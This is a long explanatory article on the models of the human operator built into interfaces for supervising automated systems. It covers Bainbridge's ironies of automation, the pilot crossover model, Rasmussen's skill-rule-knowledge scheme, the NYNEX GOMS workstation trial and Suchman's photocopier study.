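# Models of the operator in interfaces for supervising automated and AI systems

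## How an interface comes to contain a model of its operator

People supervise many machines that mostly run themselves. A reactor operator watches panels in a control room, a pilot watches an autopilot, and a programmer reads an AI coding agent's proposed actions and approves or refuses them. Each of them works through an interface, and its designer had to guess what the person would notice, how fast they would react, what they would already know, and whether they would follow instructions. These guesses make up an operator model, where "operator" means anyone who monitors a machine and can intervene in it. Some operator models are equations with measured constants, but many more are assumptions that nobody wrote down.

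The systematic study of how people and machines fit together grew out of the Second World War and became human factors engineering. Around 1980 a smaller group, several of them at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, began to examine the assumptions about operators built into designs. Practitioners of their field, cognitive systems engineering, design and evaluate the person and the machine together as one system. They have often criticised designs that suit only an idealised user who is more attentive, better trained, quicker and more obedient than real operators.

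### From a guitar to a power plant

Hollnagel and Lind (1982) argued in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* that anyone who makes a tool for other people builds in an idea of those people. They used the example of an ordinary guitar, whose maker assumes a player who is right-handed, has five fingers on each hand and is strong enough to play it. If a bicycle is made to order, an observer can more or less tell what the customer is like from the frame. Most products serve a group of users, so the idea built into them describes the group.

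Hollnagel, a psychologist, and Lind, a systems scientist, had worked together at Risø. They reserved the word "model" for a person's understanding of the machine and used "image" for the machine's representation of its operator. Designers usually build this image into the machine, and the term does not imply that the machine has a mind. Hollnagel and Lind nevertheless saw no reason in principle why a machine could not develop such an image itself.

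Hollnagel and Lind sorted images into three levels. The guitar belongs to the physical level, along with hammers, shirts and stoves. A traffic light belongs to the functional level, because its designer assumes drivers who can tell the colours apart and follow a rule for each. At the cognitive level, the designer assumes a person who makes plans and changes them based on what they know about the situation and themselves. People make this assumption about one another whenever they talk. In 1982, Hollnagel and Lind thought that probably few machines were designed with it.

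Their case for the cognitive level rests on the large industrial plant. A power station has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, and nobody can list in advance every way they might go wrong. Designers who stay on the functional level describe the operator much as they would describe a machine, by what the eye can take in and what the hand can do, and they try to keep the plant's demands within those limits. But if that description were complete, an engineer could build a device to match it and the plant would need no operator. The plant needs one because nobody has managed to describe part of the work, so the functional image leaves out the abilities for which the plant employs a person.

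This is a good argument against designing for rule-followers alone, though its premise is slightly too simple. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that companies also keep operators because automating some procedure would cost more than the product justifies, or because the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human in it. Such an operator may well be doing work that a machine could do. Hollnagel and Lind also had no finished design for the cognitive level, but they could describe the problems caused by the lack of one. Conventional control rooms showed operators the state of individual parts and left them to diagnose a failure from thousands of separate alarms. One remedy then under study was the abstraction hierarchy, a description of the plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts.

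In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983), Hollnagel and Woods argued that designers should match the machine's image to its users at the level of thinking as well as physical functions. They defined a cognitive system as one that adapts and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify what it does. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes a further part of their definition, that such a system is "concept driven" as well as data driven. Its actions depend on what it already understands, so they can't be predicted from its inputs alone. People are cognitive systems by this definition, and a joint cognitive system is a person and a machine regarded as a single system that pursues goals.

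### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

In a modern plant, the operator seldom regulates anything by hand. Automatic controllers keep thousands of variables within limits and handle start-up and shutdown, while the operator sets goals, monitors, and intervenes when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. In one form, the machine runs continuously and the person checks it occasionally, changing its settings if something seems wrong. In another, the person gives an instruction, and the machine carries it out, reports the result and waits for the next one. Wahlström (1995), in *Modeling of Human-Machine Systems*, divided the supervisor's job into detecting deviations from a target, interpreting them and correcting them.

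Bainbridge explained why this is often no easier than controlling by hand. Her ironies lie in what designers expect of operators and in the tasks they leave them. A designer may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. Yet designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble (how major is hard to say, since the people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them). A designer who tries to eliminate the operator also still leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. Twelve years later, Wahlström also reported that designers tended to automate the well-structured tasks and leave the complicated ones to the operator.

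Operators are expected to step in when the automation fails, but physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. A veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again on the day it breaks down. The job also takes more skill than average that day, because something unusual is wrong with the plant. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

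An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Laboratory studies of vigilance, which Bainbridge traced to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An operator monitoring a plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if engineers installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster and more precisely than a person, then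 no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is not clear how far that judgement can be trusted, and Bainbridge called the task "impossible".

Her paper is a review, and its evidence is uneven. The vigilance finding comes from experiments on displays where almost nothing happens, so it does not apply directly to busy screens. Other evidence is anecdotal, such as the story of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She also thought that much could be done. Operators could control by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, and designers could make automatic systems fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. But the automated systems that work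 best, and so need people least often, may need the largest investment in training.

### The pilot as part of a control loop

Designers need a usable description of the operator, and the most exact one came from aviation and gunnery. Before the Second World War, two British researchers, Crowley and Skan, warned that it might never be possible to describe a piloted aircraft mathematically, because pilots change their methods when they change aircraft. During the war, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners moved the controls of a power-driven gun. He hoped that the relation between their movements and the aiming error would be roughly linear, so that engineers could analyze the gunner with the theory they used for automatic servomechanisms. McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974) set out what three decades of such measurements had established.

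In the basic experiment a person watches a screen that shows only an error, the gap between where a machine is and where it ought to be. The target wanders in a random-looking way, and the person moves a small stick to keep the error near zero. The experimenters then change how the machine responds to the stick. In the notation of control engineering, dividing by *s* means accumulating a quantity over time, multiplying by *s* means taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds. K_c and K_p are constants of proportionality for the machine and the person. For three simple machines McRuer and Krendel obtained these results:

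| What the stick sets | Machine | Person, approximately | Person's delay τ | Person × machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | K_c | K_p·e^(−τs)/s | 0.18 s | ω_c·e^(−τs)/s |
| Speed | K_c/s | K_p·e^(−τs) | 0.14 s | ω_c·e^(−τs)/s |
| Acceleration | K_c/s² | K_p·s·e^(−τs) | 0.43 s | ω_c·e^(−τs)/s |

When the stick set the machine's speed, the pilot's hand movements were a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set acceleration, the same pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, which amounts to anticipating it, and the delay tripled. When the stick set position, a relatively untrained non-pilot responded to the accumulated error. People behaved differently with each machine, but the last column is the same for all three.

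That constant product is the crossover model. For a target that moves at frequency ω, it is ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/jω, where j is the square root of minus one. Jackson's *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* describes the whole forward path from error to machine output as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay τ. The crossover frequency ω_c is the frequency at which the product has a magnitude of one. The machine follows the target closely at frequencies well below ω_c, and the feedback has practically no effect at frequencies far above it.

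If the crossover frequency ω_c multiplied by the delay τ reaches π/2, corrections arrive so late that they add to the error, and the loop goes into sustained oscillation. This happens at a crossover frequency of about 11 radians per second with a delay of 0.14 seconds, and at under 4 with a delay of 0.43 seconds. Before anyone flies a machine, its designer can therefore calculate that requiring the pilot to anticipate leaves much less room for tight control.

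The equation describes the person and the machine together. It holds because people adjust their behaviour to compensate for the machine, so no single equation describes the human alone. McRuer and Krendel stated that the model "does not distinguish explicitly" between the two. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), which still uses the crossover model as the standard for a newer model to reproduce, includes both transport delays and lags in nerve and muscle in τ. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) notes that models of this kind represent control behaviour and do not attempt to represent psychological structure.

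The equation fits a practised person who gives one task full attention while the machine's own behaviour stays constant. Even then it leaves some of the person's movements unexplained, and this residue, which engineers call the remnant, looks like random noise. McRuer and Krendel stated these conditions openly. They also objected to treating the pilot as an afterthought in the design, and they counted the effort of adapting as a burden. The equation does not cover a supervisor who has touched nothing for three hours. Wahlström notes that modellers turned to queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to describe people who watch many instruments for a deviation.

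### The operator as an information processor

A looser family of models borrows its vocabulary from communications engineering and computing. Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) wanted research into normal adults as "seeing, hearing, manipulating, talking, and understanding mechanisms". Paul Fitts, one of the founders of human factors engineering, extended the idea to movement in *The information capacity of the human motor system* (1954), which treated the motor system as having a capacity, like a telephone line. Jens Rasmussen, the central figure at Risø, still used this language in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974).

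Such models are useful because people can only read so fast and remember so much, and a display that demands more will fail. But designers go wrong when they treat these limits as a complete description of the operator. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (2001) describes how the laboratory observed professional operators at work, and Bainbridge drew on similar observations to describe what process operators keep in their heads. This is very different from holding a telephone number in short-term memory. Operators retain few raw readings, but they remember conclusions and predictions that help them decide what to do next. *Cognitive systems engineering from information processing to meaning processing* (2018) makes a moderate version of this point, that the limits are real but the context of the work can change how much they matter and may offer ways around them.

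Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, try to explain why designers come to treat the operator as a machine, whether or not they mean to. Any computer program is formally an automaton. It has sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, and rules that determine its next state and next output. In a given state it can use only certain inputs. If the operator supplies anything else, the program either does nothing useful, perhaps falling back on a default, or misinterprets the input and enters a state that nobody foresaw. To prevent this, the designer needs operators to choose from a fixed set of responses, which requires them to read each display in one of the ways the designer had in mind. An operator who reliably does this is also an automaton, at least while doing the job. Menus are an everyday example of this restriction because they remove the other options.

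The reasoning holds for inputs but is less convincing about interpretation, because a person can read a screen in a way the designer never imagined and still press a sensible button. The reasoning does show that the functional image can get into a design without anyone having held a mechanical theory of human nature.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen later stopped looking for one model. He had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, according to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Surfing Complexity. From such work he distinguished three ways people control their actions: by practised skill, by learned rule, and by reasoning from knowledge of how a system works. Each uses a different kind of information, which Rasmussen called signals, signs and symbols respectively.

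He illustrated all three with one flow meter. An operator who keeps the needle on a set point, following each small movement without thinking about it, acts from skill, and the needle is a signal. If the valve is closed and the needle stands above zero, the reading is a sign that prompts the operator to apply a known rule, which is to recalibrate the meter. If the needle still stands above zero after recalibration, the rule no longer helps. The reading then becomes a symbol that the operator uses to reason about pipes and flows, and the operator may suspect a leak.

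The instrument stayed the same throughout, so a designer cannot determine how people will use a display by its form alone. People also do not move easily from following rules to reasoning. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the crew faced a situation for which no one had written a procedure. An operator later told the US Congress that they had been trying to work out which procedure applied.

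The other operator models also fit into the scheme. The crossover model covers skill, responding to a traffic light means following a rule, and Hollnagel and Lind's cognitive level applies when the operator has run out of rules. Rasmussen expected good equations mainly for skilled routine. He thought designers would have to make do with qualitative categories for reasoning in unfamiliar situations, which limits the scheme's usefulness. Wahlström complained that such descriptive models hardly allow a designer to compare proposed layouts.

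One proposal was to give operators displays suited to their type of skill. Bainbridge objected that the same person may handle the same task by reflex on a quiet day and by careful thought on a bad one, so a display fitted to someone's general level could confuse them. William Rouse, an American engineer, had suggested that the computer might detect which kind of skill the operator was using and change the display to match. Such a computer would form its own image of its operator, the possibility Hollnagel and Lind had left open. Bainbridge observed that Rouse had not said how to do this, and that nobody knew how operators would cope with displays that changed without their asking.

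### What automation does to the rest of the job

Before designers can fit an interface to the operator, they have to decide what the operator will do. For a long time the standard aid was Fitts's list. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by Fitts, introduced the list. It gives what people do better than machines, such as improvising, recognising patterns and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as reacting quickly, repeating a routine and calculating. The designer breaks the work into functions and gives each one to whichever side does it better. The report was more careful than many of its later users. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines would eventually be able to do, and it noted that cost and the upkeep of skills might also matter.

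Researchers in cognitive systems engineering object to the step in which one side hands a function to the other. The procedure works only if people and machines are interchangeable, so that a machine can take over one piece of the work without changing the rest. Hollnagel and Dekker call this assumption the substitution principle and argue that it holds when parts neither interact nor wear. In a control room or a cockpit the parts interact all the time, so a new machine changes the work that people still do and often creates new work.

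The example comes from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods in the operating theatre. A hospital had introduced new computerised equipment to monitor patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff devised an elaborate routine to carry out before each operation. They plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed every channel, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought up that window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time, a chore that no comparison of human and machine strengths would have predicted.

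Bainbridge had collected evidence that the changes can go in either direction. In one study of pilots, those using the autopilot reported planning ahead less in abnormal flying conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions, but more when the aircraft had an emergency. In another, people controlled a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit. She agreed with those who called the list "no longer sufficient". For some decisions, a plain comparison of abilities is still enough. For example, no person can respond in time to a reactor fault that develops within seconds. Bainbridge held that if a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

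Hollnagel and Woods's alternative to dividing up the work in this way is to treat the person and the machine as a joint cognitive system. The designer asks how well the two perform together and what each has to do to keep the other effective. Control engineers had in a sense taken this approach earlier, since the crossover model is a tested equation for a joint system. Nobody has produced a comparable equation for a crew diagnosing a fault they have never seen.

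### When the real operator differs

This research has several terms for what a person supervising an automated machine can lack. One is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The manual operators who came to work early were acquiring it. A supervisor can lose it even with every instrument in plain view, because seeing the readings is only the first part of it.

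Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, so identifying it depends on what counts as adequate. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it had run acceptably for a long time, which is a response to its good record. Constant checking can also make performance worse. She cites a study in which computer assistance had this effect because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

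Work-as-imagined is how designers and managers think people do a job, and work-as-done is how people actually do it. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, the two always differ because nobody can foresee all the conditions of the work, and people's readiness to adapt keeps the system running anyway. They cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in situations its writers never considered. Their argument rests on cases and does not measure how often adaptations help or do harm, and they still want to keep variation within acceptable limits. An operator model is work-as-imagined applied to a person, which they call "worker-as-imagined".

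When real operators turn out to differ from the model, training and strict procedures can change the operators to fit it, or a redesign can change the model. Critics of training in the 1950s compared it to the bed of Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs until they fitted. Choosing sensibly between training and redesign requires knowing what operator the designers assumed, which often has to be inferred from what the interface requires people to do. It also requires knowing whether the designers relied on measurements of practised pilots, observation of people at work, or only their own expectations, and what happened when real people turned out to be different.

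## Telephone operators and photocopier users: two tests of an idealised user

Designers occasionally write down their assumptions about a user in enough detail for someone else to test them. Researchers tested such assumptions on telephone operators in New England and on people using a new photocopier at Xerox, with opposite results. By assuming an expert who never hesitates, the telephone researchers predicted the effect of a new workstation to within a few hundredths of a second per call. The photocopier's designers assumed that the user would be carrying out a plan, and the machine gave the wrong guidance to people trying to follow its instructions.

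### An expert who makes no mistakes

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed GOMS around 1980 to calculate how long a practised person will take to do a computer task. The letters stand for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Goals are what the user wants to achieve. "Operators" here are elementary actions, such as a keystroke or a glance, not people. A method is a familiar sequence of actions and subgoals that reaches a goal. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* explains that if the user has more than one method, a selection rule determines which one they use in a given context. In the simplest version of GOMS, the analyst adds up the times of the keystrokes and other small actions.

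The person in such a model knows the job thoroughly and makes no errors. In Rasmussen's terms, this person works by skill and rule and never has to reason from knowledge. Bannon objected in *Discovering the Human Actors in Human Factors* (1989) that such models describe what users should do rather than what they do, and that they cover a very narrow range of activity. He doubted that extending them would remove the problem.

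NYNEX, an American telephone company, then provided a good opportunity to find out how much this matters. It was considering replacing the workstations of its toll and assistance operators, who answered when a caller dialled 0 and put through calls such as collect and calling-card calls. For each call they had to establish who would pay, at what rate, and when the connection was complete enough for them to leave it. They handled so many calls that spending one second less on each, on average, would save the company about $3 million a year.

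*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) explains why the job suited GOMS. An operator handled hundreds of calls a day, often for years, and recognised each kind of call instead of working out what to do. The task was so constrained that there was often only one correct way to do it. The workstation also prevented many errors, for example by not releasing a call until the operator had entered all the required information. In a job like this, people's actual behaviour is unusually close to what they should do.

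### The critical path through a call

Even so, the ordinary form of GOMS failed on the first call the researchers tried. A customer asked to charge a call to a calling card, and the operator keyed in the 14-digit number. Adding up the time for each action gave 17.85 seconds, but the call on the videotape had lasted 13 seconds. The operator had been typing while the customer was still speaking, and the sum counted that time twice.

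Gray and colleagues therefore used the CPM-GOMS version, which assumes that a person perceives, thinks and moves with three separate processors. Each processor does one thing at a time, but the three can run at once unless one needs something from another. The analyst draws each action as a box, joins it to the boxes that must wait for it, and looks for the chain that takes longest, which project managers call the critical path. The call lasts as long as this chain, and an action outside it can take somewhat longer without lengthening the call.

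The start of a call shows how this works. Suppose that the company's computers begin fetching the first line of information at the same moment as the operator decides to look for it. With the durations that Gray and colleagues used, the sequence is as follows:

| Who or what | Action | Duration (ms) | Finished at (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Fetch the information | 400 | 400 |
| Workstation | Put it on the screen | 30 | 430 |
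| Operator | Decide to look for it | 50 | 50 |
| Operator | Start an eye movement | 50 | 100 |
| Operator | Move the eyes | 180 | 280 |
| Operator | Read and understand the code | 290 | 720 |
| Operator | Check that it is what they expected | 50 | 770 |

The operator's eyes are in position after 280 milliseconds, but there is nothing to read until 430. Reading can't start until both chains finish, so the total is max(400 + 30, 50 + 50 + 180) + 290 + 50 = 770 milliseconds. The operator's chain has 150 milliseconds of slack, so a screen layout that halved the eye movement would save no time. Any delay added to the computers' chain makes the call longer by the same amount.

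### The new workstation in use

The proposed workstation looked like an obvious improvement. It had a sharper display with windows and icons, it filled the screen faster, and its designers had put the most common keys close together and removed keystrokes from most kinds of call. A simple estimate of the benefit, made without any psychology, subtracts 280 milliseconds for each keystroke saved and 880 milliseconds for the faster screen. By that estimate, calls would be 4.1 seconds (18.6 per cent) shorter, which would be worth $12.2 million a year. Such expectations had persuaded the company to pay for a full trial.

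To build their models, Gray and colleagues videotaped experienced operators handling scripted calls on the old workstation and chose one call of each of 15 kinds. They took speaking and typing times from the tape, and times for invisible actions, such as deciding to look at something, from earlier laboratory research. They then modelled the same 15 calls on the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. Their models of the old workstation included the unnecessary keystrokes they saw operators make, while those of the new one assumed that users would generally follow the manual. This should have favoured the new workstation, but the models still predicted that it would be 0.63 seconds slower per call.

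The company ran its trial separately, in a working office with real customers. It chose 24 of the 54 operators who volunteered for the new workstation and matched each with a colleague on the old one who had a similar schedule and average call time. The matched colleagues did not know they were in a study. All 48 operators had at least two years' experience. The volunteers trained for two and a half days, then both groups took ordinary calls for four months. The analysis covered 72,390 of those calls. After the volunteers had got used to the new workstation, calls on it took an average of 0.65 seconds longer than calls on the old one, with each kind of call weighted by how often it occurs. That difference would have cost the company almost $2 million a year in extra working time.

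The models also explained why calls took longer on the new workstation. An operator needs the first line on the screen to choose the right greeting, and the new workstation took 0.57 seconds longer to show that line, although it filled the rest of the screen faster. For calling-card calls, its designers had removed two keystrokes from the beginning and added one at the end. Removing the first two saved no time, because the operator had made them during the conversation, but the added one lengthened the call. The key for releasing a call had also moved, so the right hand had to press it after finishing its other work, whereas the left hand used to press it while the right was still busy. People tended to blame the trial for the surprising result before they had this explanation, and NYNEX decided not to buy the new workstation.

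The models were less exact than the near-perfect match of 0.63 and 0.65 suggests. They underestimated the length of calls on both machines by about 4 per cent, and these errors largely cancelled when Gray and colleagues subtracted one machine's predicted call length from the other's. For eight of the 15 kinds of call, the predicted length was off by more than 20 per cent, but these errors ran in both directions and evened out in the average. The models correctly predicted which machine would have shorter calls for 12 of the 15 kinds.

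The idealised expert also accounted for only a small part of each call. On the old workstation, conversation took up 64 per cent of the critical path on average, waiting for the computers 16 per cent, keying 6 per cent and reading 5 per cent. The researchers took the conversation from the videotape, so they did not have to predict what a customer might say or how an operator would make sense of it. They also left the first month out of the comparison, because GOMS describes experts and the volunteers were still learning. This was reasonable, but it means that the match holds only for people who already know the machine. The new workstation was 8.8 per cent slower than the old one in the first month and between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent slower in later months.

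### A photocopier that inferred its user's plan

Xerox had the opposite problem, because its customers did not know the machine and did not want to become experts. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), the company's copiers offered many functions, but customers could manage only three or four, which competitors' machines also had. More detailed instructions risked overwhelming people, so Xerox tried attaching a computer to guide users through the job, which it called an expert help system.

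Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what happened when people used the help system. She had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers struggle with the same copier and its written instructions. Customers had complained that the copier was too complicated, which puzzled its designers, but Suchman was as confused as the newcomers. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), reported on the help system and became a book in 1987, which Szymanski and Whalen describe as influential.

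The help system first asked what kind of document the user had and what copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, which was a fixed series of steps, and presented it as instructions on a screen. Sensors could detect a few events, such as a cover closing or paper entering the document handler, and each set of instructions ended with an action that the machine could detect. The designers assumed that a user who performed this action had understood the instructions and was carrying out the plan.

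This worked better than a printed list. The program started at the last step of the job, checked whether everything that step required was in place, and went back only as far as necessary. In one session, two people decided to repeat a copy at a reduced size while their document was still on the glass. The program skipped the instructions for placing it and went directly to the Start button, as one of them had predicted. It had no record of their earlier actions and skipped those instructions because the cover was closed.

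### Four copies of the first page

Suchman videotaped first-time users, many of them working in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they thought was going on. She then set out each session in four columns. Two recorded what the users did, one for actions the machine could not detect, such as talking and pointing, and one for the few it could. The other two recorded the machine's response and the designers' reason for it.

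In one session, a pair wanted four copies of a loose document with several pages. Earlier copiers took one page at a time, but this one took the whole stack. The columns, slightly simplified, look like this:

| What the machine could not register | What it registered | What it did | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users have several pages but load only the first | A document in the handler | Displayed the instruction to press Start | The originals are in place |
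| They look around the machine for the button and find it on the screen | Start | Made four copies and displayed the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One of them asks, "So it made four of the first?" She takes the page out and picks up the second | An empty handler | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out, so the copies are next |
| She puts in the second page, thinking that this is the next step | A document in the handler | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again | An original is still in the handler |

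The user interpreted even the last message according to her own understanding of the job, in which removing a page meant making room for another. She said she had moved the original and put in the next one.

The sensor readings were accurate, and every instruction was correct for the state the machine was in. But the sensors could not distinguish loading the first of several pages from loading a complete one-page document. Anyone standing beside the copier would have spotted the mistake from the user's question, which was in effect a request for confirmation. She looked at the screen for an answer and found a message that the copies were ready. Suchman borrowed the term "garden path" for cases like this, where people don't notice a misunderstanding and continue to build on it. The designers had foreseen this mistake, and the instructions clearly called for all the pages, but nothing in the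 recording suggests that the pair consulted those instructions. Suchman thought that people skip instructions when they believe they already know what to do.

Conversely, another pair thought the machine had gone wrong when it had not. They wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document, for which the machine first had to make a single loose master copy. When one sheet came out instead of five, they stopped to work out how to fix the supposed fault, although the screen was displaying the next step.

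Several people misunderstood "document cover", which meant a small cover inside a hinged assembly. They closed the entire assembly, which sent the program back to the instruction to open it. Some users took the repeated instruction for a new one and thought they were making progress. Others recognised it but could not tell whether to repeat the step or correct a mistake. A human instructor who saw that an instruction had failed would normally rephrase it, but the program could only display the same words again.

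Suchman's recordings show in detail how such failures arise, but not how common they are. She gave people tasks that she had already seen cause trouble for newcomers, and she did not count errors or compare the system with any other. Her users were also complete beginners, while the telephone researchers had deliberately left out the period when their experts were learning. The two studies therefore do not show that GOMS was a better theory of people than the one behind the copier. Nobody tried GOMS on beginners with a photocopier, and it would probably have done badly.

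### Vera and Simon's reply

Suchman concluded more generally that a plan leaves out most of what people have to do to carry it through. She opened the thesis by comparing two ways to navigate. A European navigator charts a course, steers by it, and changes the chart before responding to anything unexpected. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards a destination and adjusts to the wind, waves and stars along the way. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is basically of the Trukese kind, including the European's, and that people use plans to prepare for an action or to explain it afterwards. On this view, the copier's designers had mistaken a description of the job for the way people do it.

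Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied to this line of work in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993. They argued that a program working with symbols and plans can also take in new information and change what it does as it runs, so people's constant adjustment to circumstances is no reason to stop describing their thinking in those terms. Suchman answered that she did not deny that people have plans, but wanted to know how they use them in a particular situation, which a description of the plan does not explain. In later remarks in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she said that plans are useful in many ways but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

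The copier does not settle this disagreement, because it was a poor example of what Vera and Simon were defending. It had very few sensors and could not revise its estimate of what the user was doing. A system that prompted the user for the number of pages in the document could have caught the mistake with the loose sheets. But someone would first have had to anticipate that mistake, and the designers' precaution against it, a sentence in the instructions, had not worked. Suchman's narrower finding, that a machine may receive exactly the expected input from a person who means something else by it, is more useful to designers.

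### The user as a part of the machine

Other researchers studied how designers impose their idea of the user on real people. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist who had commented on early drafts of Suchman's thesis, observed usability trials at a company that made microcomputers. In a 1991 essay, he argued that in such trials staff decide who counts as a user and what counts as using the machine correctly, as well as learning what users are like, and that the finished product then steers people towards using it that way. He called this "configuring the user".

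In 1992 the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich compared technical objects to film scripts, because their designers assign roles to the people and things around them. One example was a solar lighting kit that French engineers had designed for use in Africa. They gave it non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires to stop people from damaging it by tampering, but this also made the kit hard to adapt to a particular building. People do not have to accept the role they are given, and Akrich was interested in both what designers intended and what people did with the objects. Woolgar's and Akrich's studies are interpretations of particular cases. They can help readers notice an operator model, but not predict how large its effect will be.

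Hollnagel and Dekker's argument that a program forces its user to behave like an automaton is more exact. In their notation, λ: S × We → S gives the machine's next state and δ: S × We → O its next output, where S is the set of internal states, We the inputs and O the outputs. On the copier, "a document is in the handler" was one member of We. Users could produce this input by loading everything or by loading only the first of several pages, and they meant something different by each. Since λ and δ depend only on the state and the input, the machine had to respond the same way to both.

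A completely unknown input would have been less harmful, because the machine would probably have done nothing, and the copier's users noticed when nothing happened. In one session, two people took their originals out of the handler when they should have removed the copies. After about 15 seconds without a response, they looked at the instruction again and found their mistake.

The telephone workstation was also an automaton, and it restricted its users more tightly than the copier did. This did little harm because the operator handled the unpredictable part of the job. Customers could phrase a request however they liked, leave out half of it or digress, and the operator converted what they said into a few standard keystrokes. Hollnagel and Dekker's argument is therefore strongest where no one is available to do this conversion, or where the machine would need information about the user's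 own understanding.

Designers can also include human error in the model instead of assuming that users make no mistakes. *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* (Breen, 2010) discusses how Paul Curzon and Ann Blandford tried this for a vending machine. The machine takes a £1 coin and has one button for a 50p chocolate bar and another for the 50p change. Their simulated user wants chocolate and may walk away after getting it. They tried to prove by computer that users always leave with goods and money worth as much as the money they arrived with. The proof failed because the user could leave without the change, and it succeeded when they redesigned the machine to return the change first.

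Breen thought the method valuable but pointed out that it leaves out the physical machine. Delivering the chocolate and the change in the same tray at the same moment would probably also solve the problem, but a designer who looks only at the formal model would have no reason to think of that, since the model has no trays. Another limitation is that the method can find only errors that somebody has already put into the simulated user.

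Hollnagel and Dekker call the assumed person the "worker-as-imagined", a term that refers to a contradiction as well as an error of fact. This worker complies with the design almost all the time but becomes creative when something happens that the designers did not foresee. This creativity has hardly any formal place in the design process, although the system may depend on it. The copier's users had to follow the instructions exactly and also work out which of two covers the instructions meant. Hollnagel and Dekker's most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had to respond to software they did not know was there.

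Their remedy is to ask people why their way of working makes sense to them and what hinders them. They have used such questions in their own research but do not report testing whether the questions lead to better designs.

### How much of this holds for supervision

The two studies suggest that an idealised user predicts real behaviour well when the task is routine, so that there is normally one sensible way to do it, the user is practised, and the machine's inputs cover every difference in the user's meaning that affects the outcome. The telephone operators met the first two conditions and, with a person to interpret the customer, came close to the third. The first-time copier users met none of them fully, since even copying, which is routine for someone who knows the machine, was a puzzle for them.

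Some of a supervisor's work meets these conditions. Acknowledging a familiar alarm or changing a setting at the start of a shift is much like handling a telephone call, and a designer could reasonably use the same methods to estimate how long it takes. Emergency interventions are different, because there may be no ready-made method and, as Bainbridge pointed out, the operator is likely to be out of practice. The control panel's input is also limited, because it can register that an operator has acknowledged an alarm but not what the operator thinks the alarm means.

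The telephone company also needed only an average. It could accept large errors for individual kinds of call because they evened out over the millions of calls it handled in a year. The safety of a reactor or an aircraft can depend on how one person responds on a single occasion, and an average over many ordinary days is a very poor guide to that response.

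## Expert systems that leave a person to catch their errors

The telephone operators at NYNEX turned what customers said into a few keystrokes that the workstation could use. In the early 1980s, the designers of expert systems gave doctors and technicians a similar job. An expert system applies a specialist's rules to a problem such as diagnosing an infection or a machine fault, and the user has to enter the facts. Users also had the harder job of catching wrong answers, because the program was usually but not always right. This design assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer and is free to reject it.

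### Woods's computer consultant

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a "hypothetical computer consultant". The user starts a session and the program asks for data, which the user finds and types in. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods left readers to judge how many real products fitted this description, but he noted that some expert systems already worked this way and that commercial pressure favoured building more.

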